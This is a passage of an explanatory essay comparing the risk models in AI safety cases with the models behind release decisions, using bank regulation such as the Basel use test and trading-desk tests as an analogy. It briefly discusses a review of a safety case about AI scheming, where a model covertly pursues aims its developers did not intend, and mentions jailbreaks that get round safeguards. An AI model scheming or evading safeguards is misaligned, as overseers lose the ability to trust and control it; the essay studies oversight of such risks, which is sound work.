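# Consistency between the risk models in AI safety cases and the models behind deployment decisions

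## What are the two kinds of model, and what would make them the same?

Companies that develop advanced AI systems judge how dangerous those systems are in two settings. In documents for regulators, outside reviewers or the public, they argue that a system is safe enough to use. Internally, they decide whether to release it, who gets access, what to watch for afterwards and when to withdraw it. Each judgement depends on a model of how the system could cause harm and how likely that is, and the two models can differ. Banks, nuclear operators and airlines have long faced the question of whether such models should be allowed to differ, and by how much, but it is fairly new for AI developers.

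In AI, "model" usually means a trained neural network, such as the one behind a chatbot, but in risk analysis it means a description of how things go wrong. A *risk model* describes the steps from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to a harm, with an estimate, in numbers or words, of how likely and severe the harm is. An *AI system* is the trained network together with its tools, its safeguards and the rules on who may use it.

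### The safety case and the risk model under it

A *safety case* sets out the reasons and the evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the military adopted it later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system, safeguards and users the argument covers. The objectives define "safe enough", and the arguments connect them to the evidence, such as test results and expert reports. Typically the developer writes the case before a major decision, somebody else reviews it, and the board or a regulator then uses it in making the decision.

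Buhl and colleagues include a short sketch of a safety case for an AI system. The case's objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. To support this, experts name certain dangerous capabilities as red lines, and tests then show that the system has not crossed them. No step converts a test result into a probability, so the conclusion that the risk is below one in ten million depends on the judgment of the experts who set the red lines. The sketch is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case of this form would be sound, but it shows how a safety case can depend on a risk model that nobody has written out.

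*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes what a written-out risk model would contain. Most of the team work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. The paper defines risk modelling as a close combination of scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the chain from the first event to the final harm, including the preconditions, the human actions and the barriers that may hold or fail. Risk estimation then attaches a likelihood and a severity. On this definition, a test score is not an estimate of risk. A score on a test of hacking skill, for example, describes a source of danger, and a risk model has to combine it with other inputs to produce an estimate in units of harm.

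Touzet and colleagues also insist that a safety case is not a risk model, because a safety case writer looks for the minimum evidence that would credibly support the claim of safety, while a risk modeller looks for the ways harm could come about. A safety case can therefore succeed while whole families of failure go unexamined, a danger they discuss under the name "argumentative closure", with reference to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Safety case writers also practise substitution, replacing a claim they cannot test with a related one they can. This is reasonable in an argument but makes it harder to see how harm would actually occur. Touzet and colleagues therefore want the risk model to come first and to feed the safety case. A developer who claims to have identified and estimated all the key hazards should be able to produce the scenarios and estimates as evidence.

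Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, reach nearly the same order by a different argument. In their field, risk assessment has always come before the safety case and informed it, and they complain that writers on AI safety cases have adopted the term "safety case" but dropped much of the work that should support one. They would call a safety case without a risk assessment a bad safety case. Touzet and colleagues go further and hold that even a perfect safety case would not by default map all the paths to harm. For practical purposes the disagreement is small, because on either view there is an identifiable *safety-case risk model*, meaning the risk model on which the argument rests, whether written out or implied. A *risk report*, the periodic document in which a developer states and defends its estimate of the risk from its AI systems, also rests on a risk model that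 can be identified.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that people make 200 serious attempts a year to misuse an AI system for some grave crime. The safeguards stop most of them, but 2% get past, which leaves 4 attempts a year in which the attacker has the system's help. In each of those the help adds 0.5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, say from 1% to 1.5%. All these figures are invented. Multiplied together they give

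200 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.02

added incidents a year, or one in fifty years on average. The developer tolerates 0.05, one in twenty years. The distance between 0.02 and 0.05 is the *safety margin*.

Whoever writes the safety case has to defend all three factors. Police or intelligence figures might support the 200, and the results of a red team, people whose job is to break the safeguards, might support the 2%. A trial that compares people who have the AI system with people who have only a search engine might support the 0.5 points. Each factor is a *load-bearing assumption*, one whose failure would change the conclusion. If the true value of any one factor is more than 2.5 times its estimate, the total passes 0.05.

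The release committee may never see the multiplication. Suppose its only rule is to release if the red team gets past the safeguards in no more than 5% of its attempts. That rule is the committee's *decision model*, meaning whatever people in practice use to decide on release, access, monitoring or withdrawal. A decision model can be a risk model, a threshold, a checklist or somebody's judgement.

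The rule depends on a risk model, even though it does not mention harm, attackers or years. Its 5% threshold is the tolerated 0.05 added incidents a year divided by 200 attempts a year and then by 0.005. The threshold is right as long as those last two figures hold. If attempts rise to 400 a year, a system that just passes at 5% adds 0.1 incidents a year, double the limit, and a committee that knows only the rule cannot tell that the limit has been exceeded.

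The monitoring team, by contrast, sees only the attempts that the safeguards flagged and the bypasses discovered afterwards. It might raise the alarm at more than 10 known bypasses in a year, because 10 × 0.005 is again 0.05 added incidents. It cannot observe how much the system helped anyone or count the bypasses that nobody noticed. If it finds only half of all bypasses, 10 known bypasses mean 20 real ones and 0.1 added incidents.

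### Thresholds and the models behind them

Real release rules mostly look like the committee's. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists capability thresholds as the approach developers adopt most often in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance at helping a novice with a biological weapon, beyond which the developer requires extra safeguards before going ahead.

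*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a developer should set a capability threshold. The developer first sets a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that it will accept. It then builds risk models of the main paths to harm and uses them to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit without new safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. This is the same division that produced the 5%, applied to a harder problem. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies then decide mainly by the capability threshold, because capabilities are much easier to measure than risks and estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. This is a serious argument for using a decision model that is simpler than the risk model behind it.

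A capability threshold only works if somebody has already modelled the risk behind it. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues had the impression that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. A threshold set this way rests on a risk model that omits likelihoods. They point out that this can make the threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access or society may have raised its defences. It could as easily be too lax, if there are more attackers than expected. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats AI systems as one part of a wider social infrastructure that is also adapting, and therefore expects developers to keep revising their thresholds. The risk model behind a threshold thus has to cover the outside world as well as the AI system.

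Standard risk management separates risk analysis from risk evaluation, while a threshold combines them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats them as successive stages. Risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, and risk evaluation, which includes the deployment decision, determines whether that risk is acceptable. A bare "5%" does not show the analysis behind it. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to justify the developer's thresholds as well as confirm that the system falls below them. The justification should make explicit the assumption that a system below the thresholds is safe enough.

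### Four grades of consistency

Someone who says that the safety case and the release decision should rest on "the same" risk model could mean at least four different things.

1. The same artefact. The safety-case author, the committee and the monitoring team all work from one calculation. When somebody changes the 2% to 3%, everyone's estimate moves from 0.02 to 0.03.
2. A common core with documented adjustments. Everyone shares the scenario and the base figures, and may alter them for a purpose of their own on condition that they record what they changed and why. A cautious committee might double the 2% to 4% and get 0.04, and anyone who reads its notes can get back to 0.02.
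3. The same assumptions about the system. The methods are separate, perhaps a calculation on one side and a checklist on the other, but both concern the same AI system: the same version, tools and safeguards, and the same *access routes*, the paths by which people or programs reach it, such as the public product, internal tools or contractors' platforms.
4. The same verdict. Both methods lead to the same answer, release or do not release, whatever happens underneath.

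The third grade can be surprisingly hard to establish. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a team of six from Arcadia Impact, City St George's and SaferAI examined a safety case that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, but they could not work out whether the "AI model" in the argument was the language model alone or also included the software around it, its long-term memory, its access to tools and its guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment", to which Google DeepMind said the case applied, meant some teams at the laboratory or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and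 Android. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the argument and the deployment concern the same system, so they cannot establish the first two grades either.

Satisfying one grade does not always mean satisfying the ones below it. A committee that triples the 2% estimate to 6% and records its reasons satisfies the second grade but reaches the opposite verdict from the safety-case author. Even a single shared calculation can yield two verdicts if the author compares the result with 5% and the committee privately compares it with 1%. For the first grade to settle the verdict, the shared artefact must include the tolerated level of risk.

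### Whether anyone uses the safety case

All four grades describe how two models relate to each other, but none establishes that the safety case affects what the developer does. That is a separate property, use, which can be tested by asking whether a different safety case would have led to a different decision. For example, would the committee have held the system back if the red team had got past the safeguards in 6% of its attempts? *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) comes close to this test in its first exercise for decision-makers, which is to identify the claims that matter for their decision and those that "could be removed without changing your decision". If a committee finds that it could remove all of the claims, the safety case played no part in its decision.

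Safety engineers have disparaging names for such cases. Feakins and colleagues cite "shelf-ware" and "paper safety", which refers to documents that rubber-stamp a conclusion. Banking supervisors guard against this with the *use test*, which requires that the risk estimates a bank shows its regulator also play an essential role inside the bank. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an AI developer uses its safety case to make decisions. The reviewers of the Gemini case read it alongside Google DeepMind's safety framework and the published summary of the model, and were still unsure whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy or had meant it only as exploratory research. They had little contact with the company, so their doubt concerns the public record, and people at Google DeepMind may well know the answer.

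Decision-makers can also use a safety case when its model and theirs are not very consistent. Suppose that the committee decides by its own checklist, but one member reads in the safety case that the 2% applies only to requests in English, and the committee delays the release in other countries for that reason. The safety case has then changed the decision, though the two models still differ in method and perhaps in assumptions. Something similar can happen after release. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical incident team that finds a jailbreak, a trick for getting round the safeguards, on social media. The team goes back to the safety case from the time of release to judge whether the existing safeguards are still enough. With the invented figures, the team would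 ask whether the jailbreak raises the 2% above 5%.

### Hard cases

Two models can agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose the safety-case author believes that the AI system barely helps criminals. The safeguards fail in 40% of attempts, but each successful misuse adds only 0.025 percentage points to the criminal's chance of success, so the estimate is 200 × 0.4 × 0.00025 = 0.02 added incidents a year. The committee believes that the system is very dangerous but the safeguards are excellent. Only 0.2% of attempts get past them, each adding 5 percentage points, so the estimate is 200 × 0.002 × 0.05, which is also 0.02. The two parties therefore reach the same verdict. Then a jailbreak spreads that works in 40% of attempts. The author's estimate stays the same because it already assumed that failure rate, but the committee's rises to 4 added incidents a year, eighty times the limit. The author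 would keep the system deployed, while the committee would withdraw it immediately.

This could easily happen in practice, because Buhl and colleagues describe it as legitimate to argue either that a system is not capable enough to do serious harm or, for more capable systems, that the safeguards work. If a developer's safety case makes the first argument while its release committee relies on the second, the developer meets the fourth grade of consistency but none above it. Agreement on the verdict is useful on the day of release, but it gives very little guidance about what to do when conditions change.

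A cautious upper bound and a best estimate can differ without conflicting. Suppose the safety-case author uses figures that are unlikely to be exceeded, 4% for the leaks and 0.6 points for the help, and gets 0.048, while the committee uses best estimates and gets 0.02. "No more than 0.048" and "about 0.02" can both be true. They would contradict each other only if the best estimate were above the bound. Touzet and colleagues found both practices in all five industries they surveyed, where engineers make some calculations deliberately pessimistic and in others try neither to overstate nor to understate the risk. If the reasons for the difference are recorded, such a pair meets the second grade.

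The difference between the two numbers matters when they fall on different sides of the limit. If the author also allows for 300 attempts instead of 200, the cautious figure rises to 0.072, which is over the limit of 0.05, while the best estimate is still under it. Neither figure is wrong, so the developer has to decide beforehand which one the limit applies to. Koessler and colleagues argue for fixing risk thresholds in advance because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know its size. The same incentives affect the choice between a bound and a best estimate.

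A committee can have the same risk model as the safety case and still not use it. Suppose it has an exact copy of the safety case's calculation but approves the release because the launch date has come. An auditor who compared the two documents would find them consistent. To detect the problem, the auditor would need meeting minutes, dates, or a case in which a bad result had delayed a release.

In the last and most uncomfortable case, the developer is fully consistent, since the author, the committee and the monitoring team consult the same model at every step, but that model is wrong. If the system's help actually adds 2 percentage points rather than 0.5, the true figure is 200 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.08. That is well over the limit, but all three parties still believe the figure is 0.02. A model that was right at first can also become wrong. If an update to the system lets 6% of attempts through,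 the true figure becomes 0.06 while every copy of the model still gives 0.02. A risk model is *stale* when its inputs no longer describe the system in use, and people who all rely on the same stale model will not correct one another.

The Gemini review contains a candidate for a shared error. The safety case rests on a theory that an AI would need both the stealth of a top human expert and some awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm covertly. The reviewers looked for severe harm caused without stealth and offered two examples. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Knight Capital is the weaker example because the loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion for severe financial harm. Both were also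 human accidents, so they bear only indirectly on an AI with hidden aims. But CrowdStrike counts against one premise of the theory, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If a release committee had adopted the same theory, its decision would have been fully consistent with the safety case, and both would have contained this gap.

Evidence that two models are consistent is poor evidence that either is accurate, and vice versa. An auditor can establish from paperwork that the models match, but judging whether either is right requires knowledge of attackers, safeguards and harms. Counting incidents adds very little to that knowledge, because the chance of a year without an added incident is about 98% if the true rate is 0.02 a year and still about 92% if it is 0.08.

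## Why must banks use the risk models they show to regulators?

A bank has far more failures to count than an AI developer, because some of its borrowers default every year. The bank estimates each borrower's chance of default, and its loan officers use the estimate to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. The regulator uses it to work out how much capital the bank must hold, meaning shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A lower estimate reduces the capital requirement, so a bank may be tempted to give its regulator a lower figure than its loan officers believe.

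### How an estimate of default sets a bank's capital

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors from many countries, writes the international standards on bank capital, and national authorities turn them into binding rules. Under its first accord, Basel I, an ordinary company loan had a risk weight of 100%, regardless of the borrower. Basel II, which German banks adopted in 2007, let banks either keep a standard approach or, with their supervisor's approval, move to the *internal ratings-based approach* (IRB), in which the bank's own estimates go into a formula for the risk weight. The main estimate is the *probability of default*, the chance that the borrower will fail to pay within a year. Under the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of it the bank would lose.

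The formula is sensitive to small changes in the estimated probability of default. According to *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), lowering that estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% for a typical company loan lowers its risk weight from 90% to 75%. If a bank has made €100 million of such loans and wants capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted loans, it needs €9 million at the higher estimate and €7.5 million at the lower one. The lower estimate frees €1.5 million, a sixth of the capital, although nothing about the borrowers has changed.

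Managers have personal reasons to want lower capital requirements. Plosser and Santos point out that listed banks often tie managers' pay to the return on equity, which is profit divided by shareholders' capital. Holding less capital against the same loans raises that return. The supervisor can challenge the bank's risk estimate, but the bank knows the borrower better and chose the statistical method.

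The Basel Committee accepted this risk because it feared that uniform requirements would discourage banks from building their own risk systems (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014). A bank might treat compliance as a sufficient response to risk, or lack the staff both to comply and to build its own system. *Basel III C*, the Yale case study cited above, traces the use of internal models in the Basel rules to a 1996 amendment on market risk, the risk of loss from changing prices. Internal models usually produced lower capital charges than the standard method, which rewarded banks for developing them. Basel II extended the use of internal models to loans.

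### Paragraph 444 and the use test

Paragraph 444 of Basel II requires a bank's ratings and its estimates of default and loss to "play an essential role" in approving credit, managing risk, allocating capital inside the bank and governing the company. A bank may not design a rating system exclusively to qualify for the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach and then use it only to supply inputs to the capital formula. The Basel Committee's 2006 newsletter *The IRB Use Test* explains the reasoning behind this requirement, known as the use test.

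The Committee argues that if a bank uses its risk estimates only to set its capital requirement, it has a reason to make that requirement small instead of making the estimates accurate. The Committee also argues that the bank has little reason to keep such estimates up to date, because nobody inside it suffers when they are wrong. Even a bank that doesn't want to deceive anyone could therefore end up with stale figures.

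An example shows how internal use is supposed to help with both. A bank holds €100 million of loans and estimates their yearly probability of default at 1%, but the true figure is 3%. It loses half of what it is owed when a borrower defaults. If it uses its estimate to set interest rates, it charges enough to cover losses of €0.5 million a year but actually loses €1.5 million. The lending department misses its profit target, and people inside the bank start to question the estimate. If the bank had given the 1% only to the regulator, the same error would have reduced the capital it had to hold, and nobody at the bank would have had reason to question it.

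For this reason, one of the newsletter's four principles requires internal use to be material enough to keep "continuous pressure" on the quality of the estimates. The estimates' role must be essential, but it need not be exclusive or even primary. The Committee lists signs that should worry a supervisor, such as capital estimates built on poorer data than the bank's other estimates, or a loss of accuracy that the bank's own processes would be unlikely to detect. Supervisors expect a bank that passes to have evidence that people using the estimates have challenged them. Looking for such evidence could expose the committee in the earlier example, which kept a perfect copy of the safety case's calculation but never consulted it.

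Another principle requires the bank to show its supervisor where the estimates enter its decisions, and whether it uses them directly, in part or in some derived form. The Committee looks for use in three broad areas: planning, the management of loans (including approval, pricing, limits and staff pay) and internal reporting. If a bank doesn't use the estimates in one of these areas, the supervisor may ask why.

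A bank's estimates need not be identical in every use. A loan officer who prices a five-year loan needs the chance of default over five years, while the capital formula takes a one-year figure. If the yearly probability is a constant 1%, the five-year probability is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, and anyone can calculate one figure from the other. The Committee also mentions differences from accounting rules, definitions of default, and floors, which are minimum values set by the regulator. Paragraph 444 requires the bank to document such differences and show that they are reasonable. A further principle requires the link between internal estimates and capital estimates to be close enough to keep pressure on the bank to get the capital estimates right. It suggests evidence of this link, such as shared data, shared computer systems or similar validation methods.

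This is the second grade of consistency, a common core with documented adjustments, plus a requirement that banks use the model in their own decisions. If a bank gave its regulator a one-year estimate of 1% and its loan officer a one-year estimate of 2% for the same borrower on the same day, the difference would need a much better explanation than the 4.9% does.

Under the last principle, supervisors should give more weight to important decisions and judge the bank as a whole, so a shortfall in one process does not by itself mean that the bank fails the assessment. An earlier consultation paper had set out detailed rules on internal use, but the Committee replaced them with these principles because it recognised that some divergence was possible. The drawback of this flexibility is that much depends on the supervisor's judgement.

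The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, has since been more specific. In *Use and experience tests* (2024), it asks firms to ensure that any deviation is justified and appropriate for the specific area of use. The PRA will not normally hold it against a firm if its internal estimates leave out regulatory floors, adjustments for an economic downturn, or the extra margin that the capital rules require for uncertainty. These all make the capital estimate more pessimistic than the internal one, as the cautious upper bound in the earlier example was more pessimistic than the best estimate.

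The PRA also requires the ranking of borrowers or loans in the capital model to play an essential role in the ranking the bank uses for its own decisions. A bank could report default probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4% for borrowers A, B and C and use 0.8%, 1.6% and 3.2% internally, because the order is the same. If its loan officers treated C as the safest of the three, a margin for uncertainty could not explain the difference. Comparing rankings is useful even when the two sets of numbers serve different purposes, but it would not reveal that a bank had halved every estimate it reports, because the order would stay the same.

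### Comparing a trading desk's two sets of profits

For trading desks, the Committee went further and turned consistency into a statistical test. A desk that trades bonds or options uses pricing models to value its positions every day. The bank also has a risk model, often a simpler one, which estimates how much the desk could lose and so determines how much capital the bank must hold against that risk. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* accepts that the models for capital and daily risk management are likely to differ, but says they should share their core design and cover the same risk factors, such as interest rates and exchange rates.

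The *profit-and-loss attribution test* checks whether simplifications in the risk model matter. The bank carries it out separately for each desk that wants to use an internal model:

1. It takes the positions that the desk held at the end of the previous day and revalues them at today's market prices, with the pricing models behind the desk's reported profit. The change in value is the *hypothetical profit or loss*. It leaves out fees, commissions and any trades made during the day.
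2. It obtains a second figure for the day from the valuation engine of the risk model, which includes only the risk factors in that model. This is the *risk-theoretical profit or loss*.
3. It collects both figures for the most recent 250 trading days, about a year.
4. It calculates two statistics from the two series and places the desk in a green, amber or red zone.

Both series are based on that day's actual market movements. The test therefore checks whether the risk model, given those movements, calculates roughly the same gains and losses as the desk does, not whether the bank predicted the movements.

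This example covers five days at an invented options desk whose risk model leaves out changes in volatility. Profits are in thousands of euros, and rank 1 is the worst day.

| Day | Hypothetical | Rank | Risk-theoretical | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | 5 | +35 | 5 |
| 2 | −30 | 2 | −10 | 2 |
| 3 | +10 | 3 | +15 | 4 |
| 4 | −60 | 1 | −20 | 1 |
| 5 | +20 | 4 | +5 | 3 |

One of the two statistics, the Spearman correlation, compares the ranks. It is 1 if both series put the days in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Here the ranks differ by one place on two days, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is

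1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9.

The other, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, compares the overall spread of results, regardless of which day each occurred. It is the largest gap, across all amounts, between the share of days on which one series was at or below an amount and the same share for the other series. The hypothetical result was −30 or worse on two of the five days, or 40%, and the risk-theoretical result was never that bad, so the gap at −30 is 0.4, the largest in the example.

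The risk model thus recognises the bad days but makes them look much milder than they were. Five days are too few for a real verdict, because each day moves a share by 0.2. Over 250 days each one moves it by only 0.004, and the Basel Committee applies these cut-offs:

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | may use its internal model |
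| Amber | neither green nor red | neither green nor red | may use its internal model, but the bank can face a capital surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | must use the standardised approach |

A gap of 0.12 corresponds to 30 days out of 250. Suppose that over a full year the options desk has a hypothetical loss of €30,000 or more on 45 days, while the risk model shows such losses on only 10. The gap is 35 days, or 0.14, which puts the desk in the red zone no matter how well the ranks agree.

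A bank needs both statistics because each can miss errors that the other detects. A risk model that halves every gain and loss has a perfect rank correlation, but if the desk's results follow a bell curve, the gap between the two distributions is about 0.16, which is enough for red. A model that produces the right mix of good and bad days but on the wrong dates can have a correlation near zero and no gap between the distributions.

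A desk in the red zone has to calculate its capital by the regulator's standardised formula. It can return to its own model only after it produces green results and meets the limits on *backtesting* over the past 12 months. Backtesting compares a desk's actual losses with the levels that its risk model predicted they would rarely exceed. Among other limits, a desk may not have more than 12 days in a year on which its loss exceeds the level that the model predicted it would exceed on one day in a hundred. The Committee requires desks to pass backtesting as well as the attribution test, which checks only whether two models agree and not whether the risk model is right. A bank can keep using internal models only if at least 10% of its market-risk capital requirement comes from qualifying desks.

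An obvious way to cheat would be to feed both series the same inputs so that they agree. The Committee lets a bank replace market data in the risk model's series with the desk's data if, for example, the two come from different suppliers, but the bank must document and justify the change. The bank may not adjust the desk's figures to match the risk model. The comparison remains useful because the reference is still the pricing the desk trades on.

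*Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB*, a comment piece in Risk.net on the Committee's new trading rules, objects that banks are finding success in the test depends more on a desk's trading strategy than on the quality of its model. Desks that hedge thoroughly have less room for error. For example, a hedged desk might gain 1,000 on one position and lose 990 on the offsetting one, for a true profit of 10. If its risk model understates the first gain by 1%, the modelled profit is zero. An unhedged desk with only the first position would have a true profit of 1,000 and a modelled profit of 990. The error is 10 in both cases, but it wipes out the modelled profit of the desk that takes less risk. A test of agreement can therefore favour the riskier business, so a regulator who relies on one has to look at what the desk does as well as at its score.

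### Evidence that banks report one risk and act on another

Three groups of economists have looked for signs that capital rules distort what banks report. Of their studies, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) examines both reported estimates and decisions most closely. It uses loan records from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and takes advantage of the fact that supervisors approved the IRB approach one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, a large bank could have some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others that were still waiting for approval.

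That allowed a comparison of different banks' estimates for the same company. Suppose a company has loans from two banks, and the loan is in an approved portfolio at the first and in a portfolio still under the standard approach at the second. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default within a year, and their estimates should be similar, but a low estimate reduces the capital required only at the first bank.

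Behn and colleagues found that banks reported systematically lower default probabilities where these affected capital. The estimates used for regulation were also 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Yet banks charged higher interest on the loans in the approved portfolios, even compared with other loans to the same firm in the same year. The pattern held every year until the data ended in 2012, through a downturn and a recovery. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the additional risk and charged for it, although the figures they reported did not reflect it.

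Interest rates are only indirect evidence of what a bank believes, since a bank with little competition in one kind of lending could charge more for reasons unconnected with default. To address this, Behn and colleagues used the capital formula, in which a small cut in a low probability of default saves far more capital than the same cut in a high one. The distortion was indeed much larger among loans with low probabilities. It was also worse under the advanced version of the approach, which leaves more estimates to the bank. Another possible problem is that banks chose which portfolios to move first, beginning with those for which they had the most data and expertise. That should have made the approved estimates better, but those estimates were worse.

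Plosser and Santos, both at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared banks' risk estimates for the same loans. Large American corporate loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that each provide a share. From 2010 to 2013, 15 banks that had adopted or were preparing for the internal approach reported their estimates for 14,870 such loans to 7,569 borrowers. For each loan and quarter, Plosser and Santos used the banks' median estimate of the probability of default as a benchmark and measured how far each bank's estimate was from it.

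Some banks' estimates were consistently lower or higher than others', with bank averages ranging from 25% below the median to 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A bank with a main capital ratio one percentage point lower reported default probabilities about 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans with a typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the difference in default probabilities between banks with low and high capital could reach one percentage point, enough to change risk-weighted loans by about a third.

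This disagreement does not by itself show who was right. A bank with little capital might have optimistic managers who see less risk everywhere. Plosser and Santos tested this explanation by following each bank over time, and found that a bank's estimates still moved with its own capital ratio. The effect was weaker for listed borrowers, where more public information leaves less scope for discretion. The default probabilities reported by banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates those banks set as lead lenders, so the figures they gave the regulator contained less of the information they used to price loans.

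The difference in bias between risky and safe loans is weak evidence that banks underreport risk to save capital. Plosser and Santos found a larger bias on risky loans and attribute it to the capital formula, since a bank has to cut a high default probability by more to save the same capital. Behn and colleagues derived the opposite prediction from the same formula and found a larger distortion on safe loans. Each result fits a motive to save capital, but neither does much to confirm it, because the formula can explain both. The comparisons of interest rates with reported risk are more informative.

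The third study, *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017), concerns trading. A bank reports a *value-at-risk*, the loss it expects to exceed on only a small share of days. At a 99% level, that means one day in a hundred, or two to three days in a trading year. If losses exceed it much more often, the bank has reported too little risk. The study counted the days when losses exceeded value-at-risk, called violations, at banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Violations rose in the quarter after a bank's equity fell. In the first draft, from 2014, a fall of one standard deviation in equity was followed by three times as many violations.

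Violations can also rise because markets are more volatile than expected, and banks' equity tends to be low in exactly those periods. Begley and colleagues therefore separate the error caused by unexpected market movements from the error that varies with the bank's incentives. They also use a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting jumps, and take the result as further support for a causal link between under-reporting and saving capital. Under-reporting was greatest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when accurate figures would have been most useful. But the study did not measure what traders or managers believed, so it is much stronger evidence that the reported figures were wrong than that banks privately held different ones.

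### What the use test could not prevent

The German banks with approved portfolios were subject to the Basel II framework, including its use test, and their estimates were still too low. This does not prove that the test is useless, because none of the three studies compares banks with a use test to similar banks without one. The under-reporting might have been worse without the test.

The German results do, however, show how banks can use an estimate in their decisions without making it more accurate. Behn and colleagues found that when a firm's reported probability of default was low, and its capital charge was therefore low too, banks in the new approach increased their lending to it more than other banks lending to the same firm did. In their account, the reform tied lending decisions more closely to the estimates, but the estimates no longer tracked actual defaults. The banks used the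 estimates partly because the capital required for a loan depended on them.

The Committee's argument holds only if someone inside the bank is worse off when the estimate is too low. In the earlier example, the lending department was worse off because it had priced its loans at 1% and suffered losses at 3%. But if the department prices its loans on its own view of the borrower and uses the official estimate only to calculate capital, a low estimate makes its business look more profitable, so internal use adds to the pressure for a low estimate.

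Pricing is also paragraph 444's example of a legitimate difference. If a supervisor noticed high interest rates on supposedly safe loans, the bank would say that the two figures covered different periods, and often that would be true. The duty to document differences lets the supervisor check this explanation. If it is right, the bank should be able to derive one figure from the other, as with the 1% and the 4.9%, but someone has to do the calculation.

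Regulators sometimes cause a bank to use a different model from the one it shows them. McNamara and colleagues report a complaint from an anonymous bank executive. The Federal Reserve had approved the bank's model, but another American supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had not. After weeks of argument over details that barely changed the results, the bank was running two versions, its own and one to placate the second supervisor. The use test exists to prevent this arrangement, though by the executive's account the bank was not trying to report less risk.

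### Why regulators limited internal models

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee concluded that it had trusted internal models too much. According to the comment in Risk.net, the Committee said in 2012 that it intended to reduce the industry's reliance on these models because the crisis suggested that some had underestimated risk.

Soon afterwards, the Committee had figures on how much banks' models differed. In an exercise that McNamara and colleagues describe, 17 international banks each calculated the capital needed for the same 42 hypothetical trading portfolios. The results ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million for one of the two most diversified portfolios, and from €8.6 million to €18.5 million for the other. Much of the variation came from defensible modelling choices, such as how many years of past prices to include. The Committee considers some variety healthy, because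 banks that all used the same model could destabilise the system together. But a threefold difference on the same portfolio gives a bank a lot of room to choose the result it prefers.

Supervisors also had trouble judging the models. By 2014 the Comptroller's office had increased its team of quantitative economists from 31 to 53, but large financial institutions offered starting salaries several times higher. Behn and colleagues note that many banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. They conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would work better, even if they measure risk less finely.

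Regulators responded with an output floor, a leverage ratio and the tests for trading desks, none of which depends on trusting the bank. The output floor stops the capital requirement from a bank's internal model from falling below a set share of what the standardised approach would require. With a hypothetical floor of 70%, a bank whose standardised requirement is €100 million and whose own model gives €55 million must hold €70 million, and lowering its estimate further would not reduce that amount. The leverage ratio compares capital with the bank's total exposures and ignores risk estimates, so a bank cannot improve it by adjusting a probability of default.

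McNamara and colleagues point out that these limits weaken the incentive to build good internal models, because a higher floor reduces what a bank can gain from one. If the floor equals the standard requirement, an internal model can only increase the capital a bank must hold, and banks no longer have a regulatory incentive to build one. By the time of the Risk.net comment, which draws on data from early 2022, European banks preparing for the new trading rules expected to cut their use of internal models drastically, and one of the largest planned to stop using them for this purpose. The standardised formulas also miss some risks because they rely on price movements from the 2008 crash, while nine of 32 large European and North American banks already based their stress calculations on the Covid-19 period.

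### How far the comparison with AI goes

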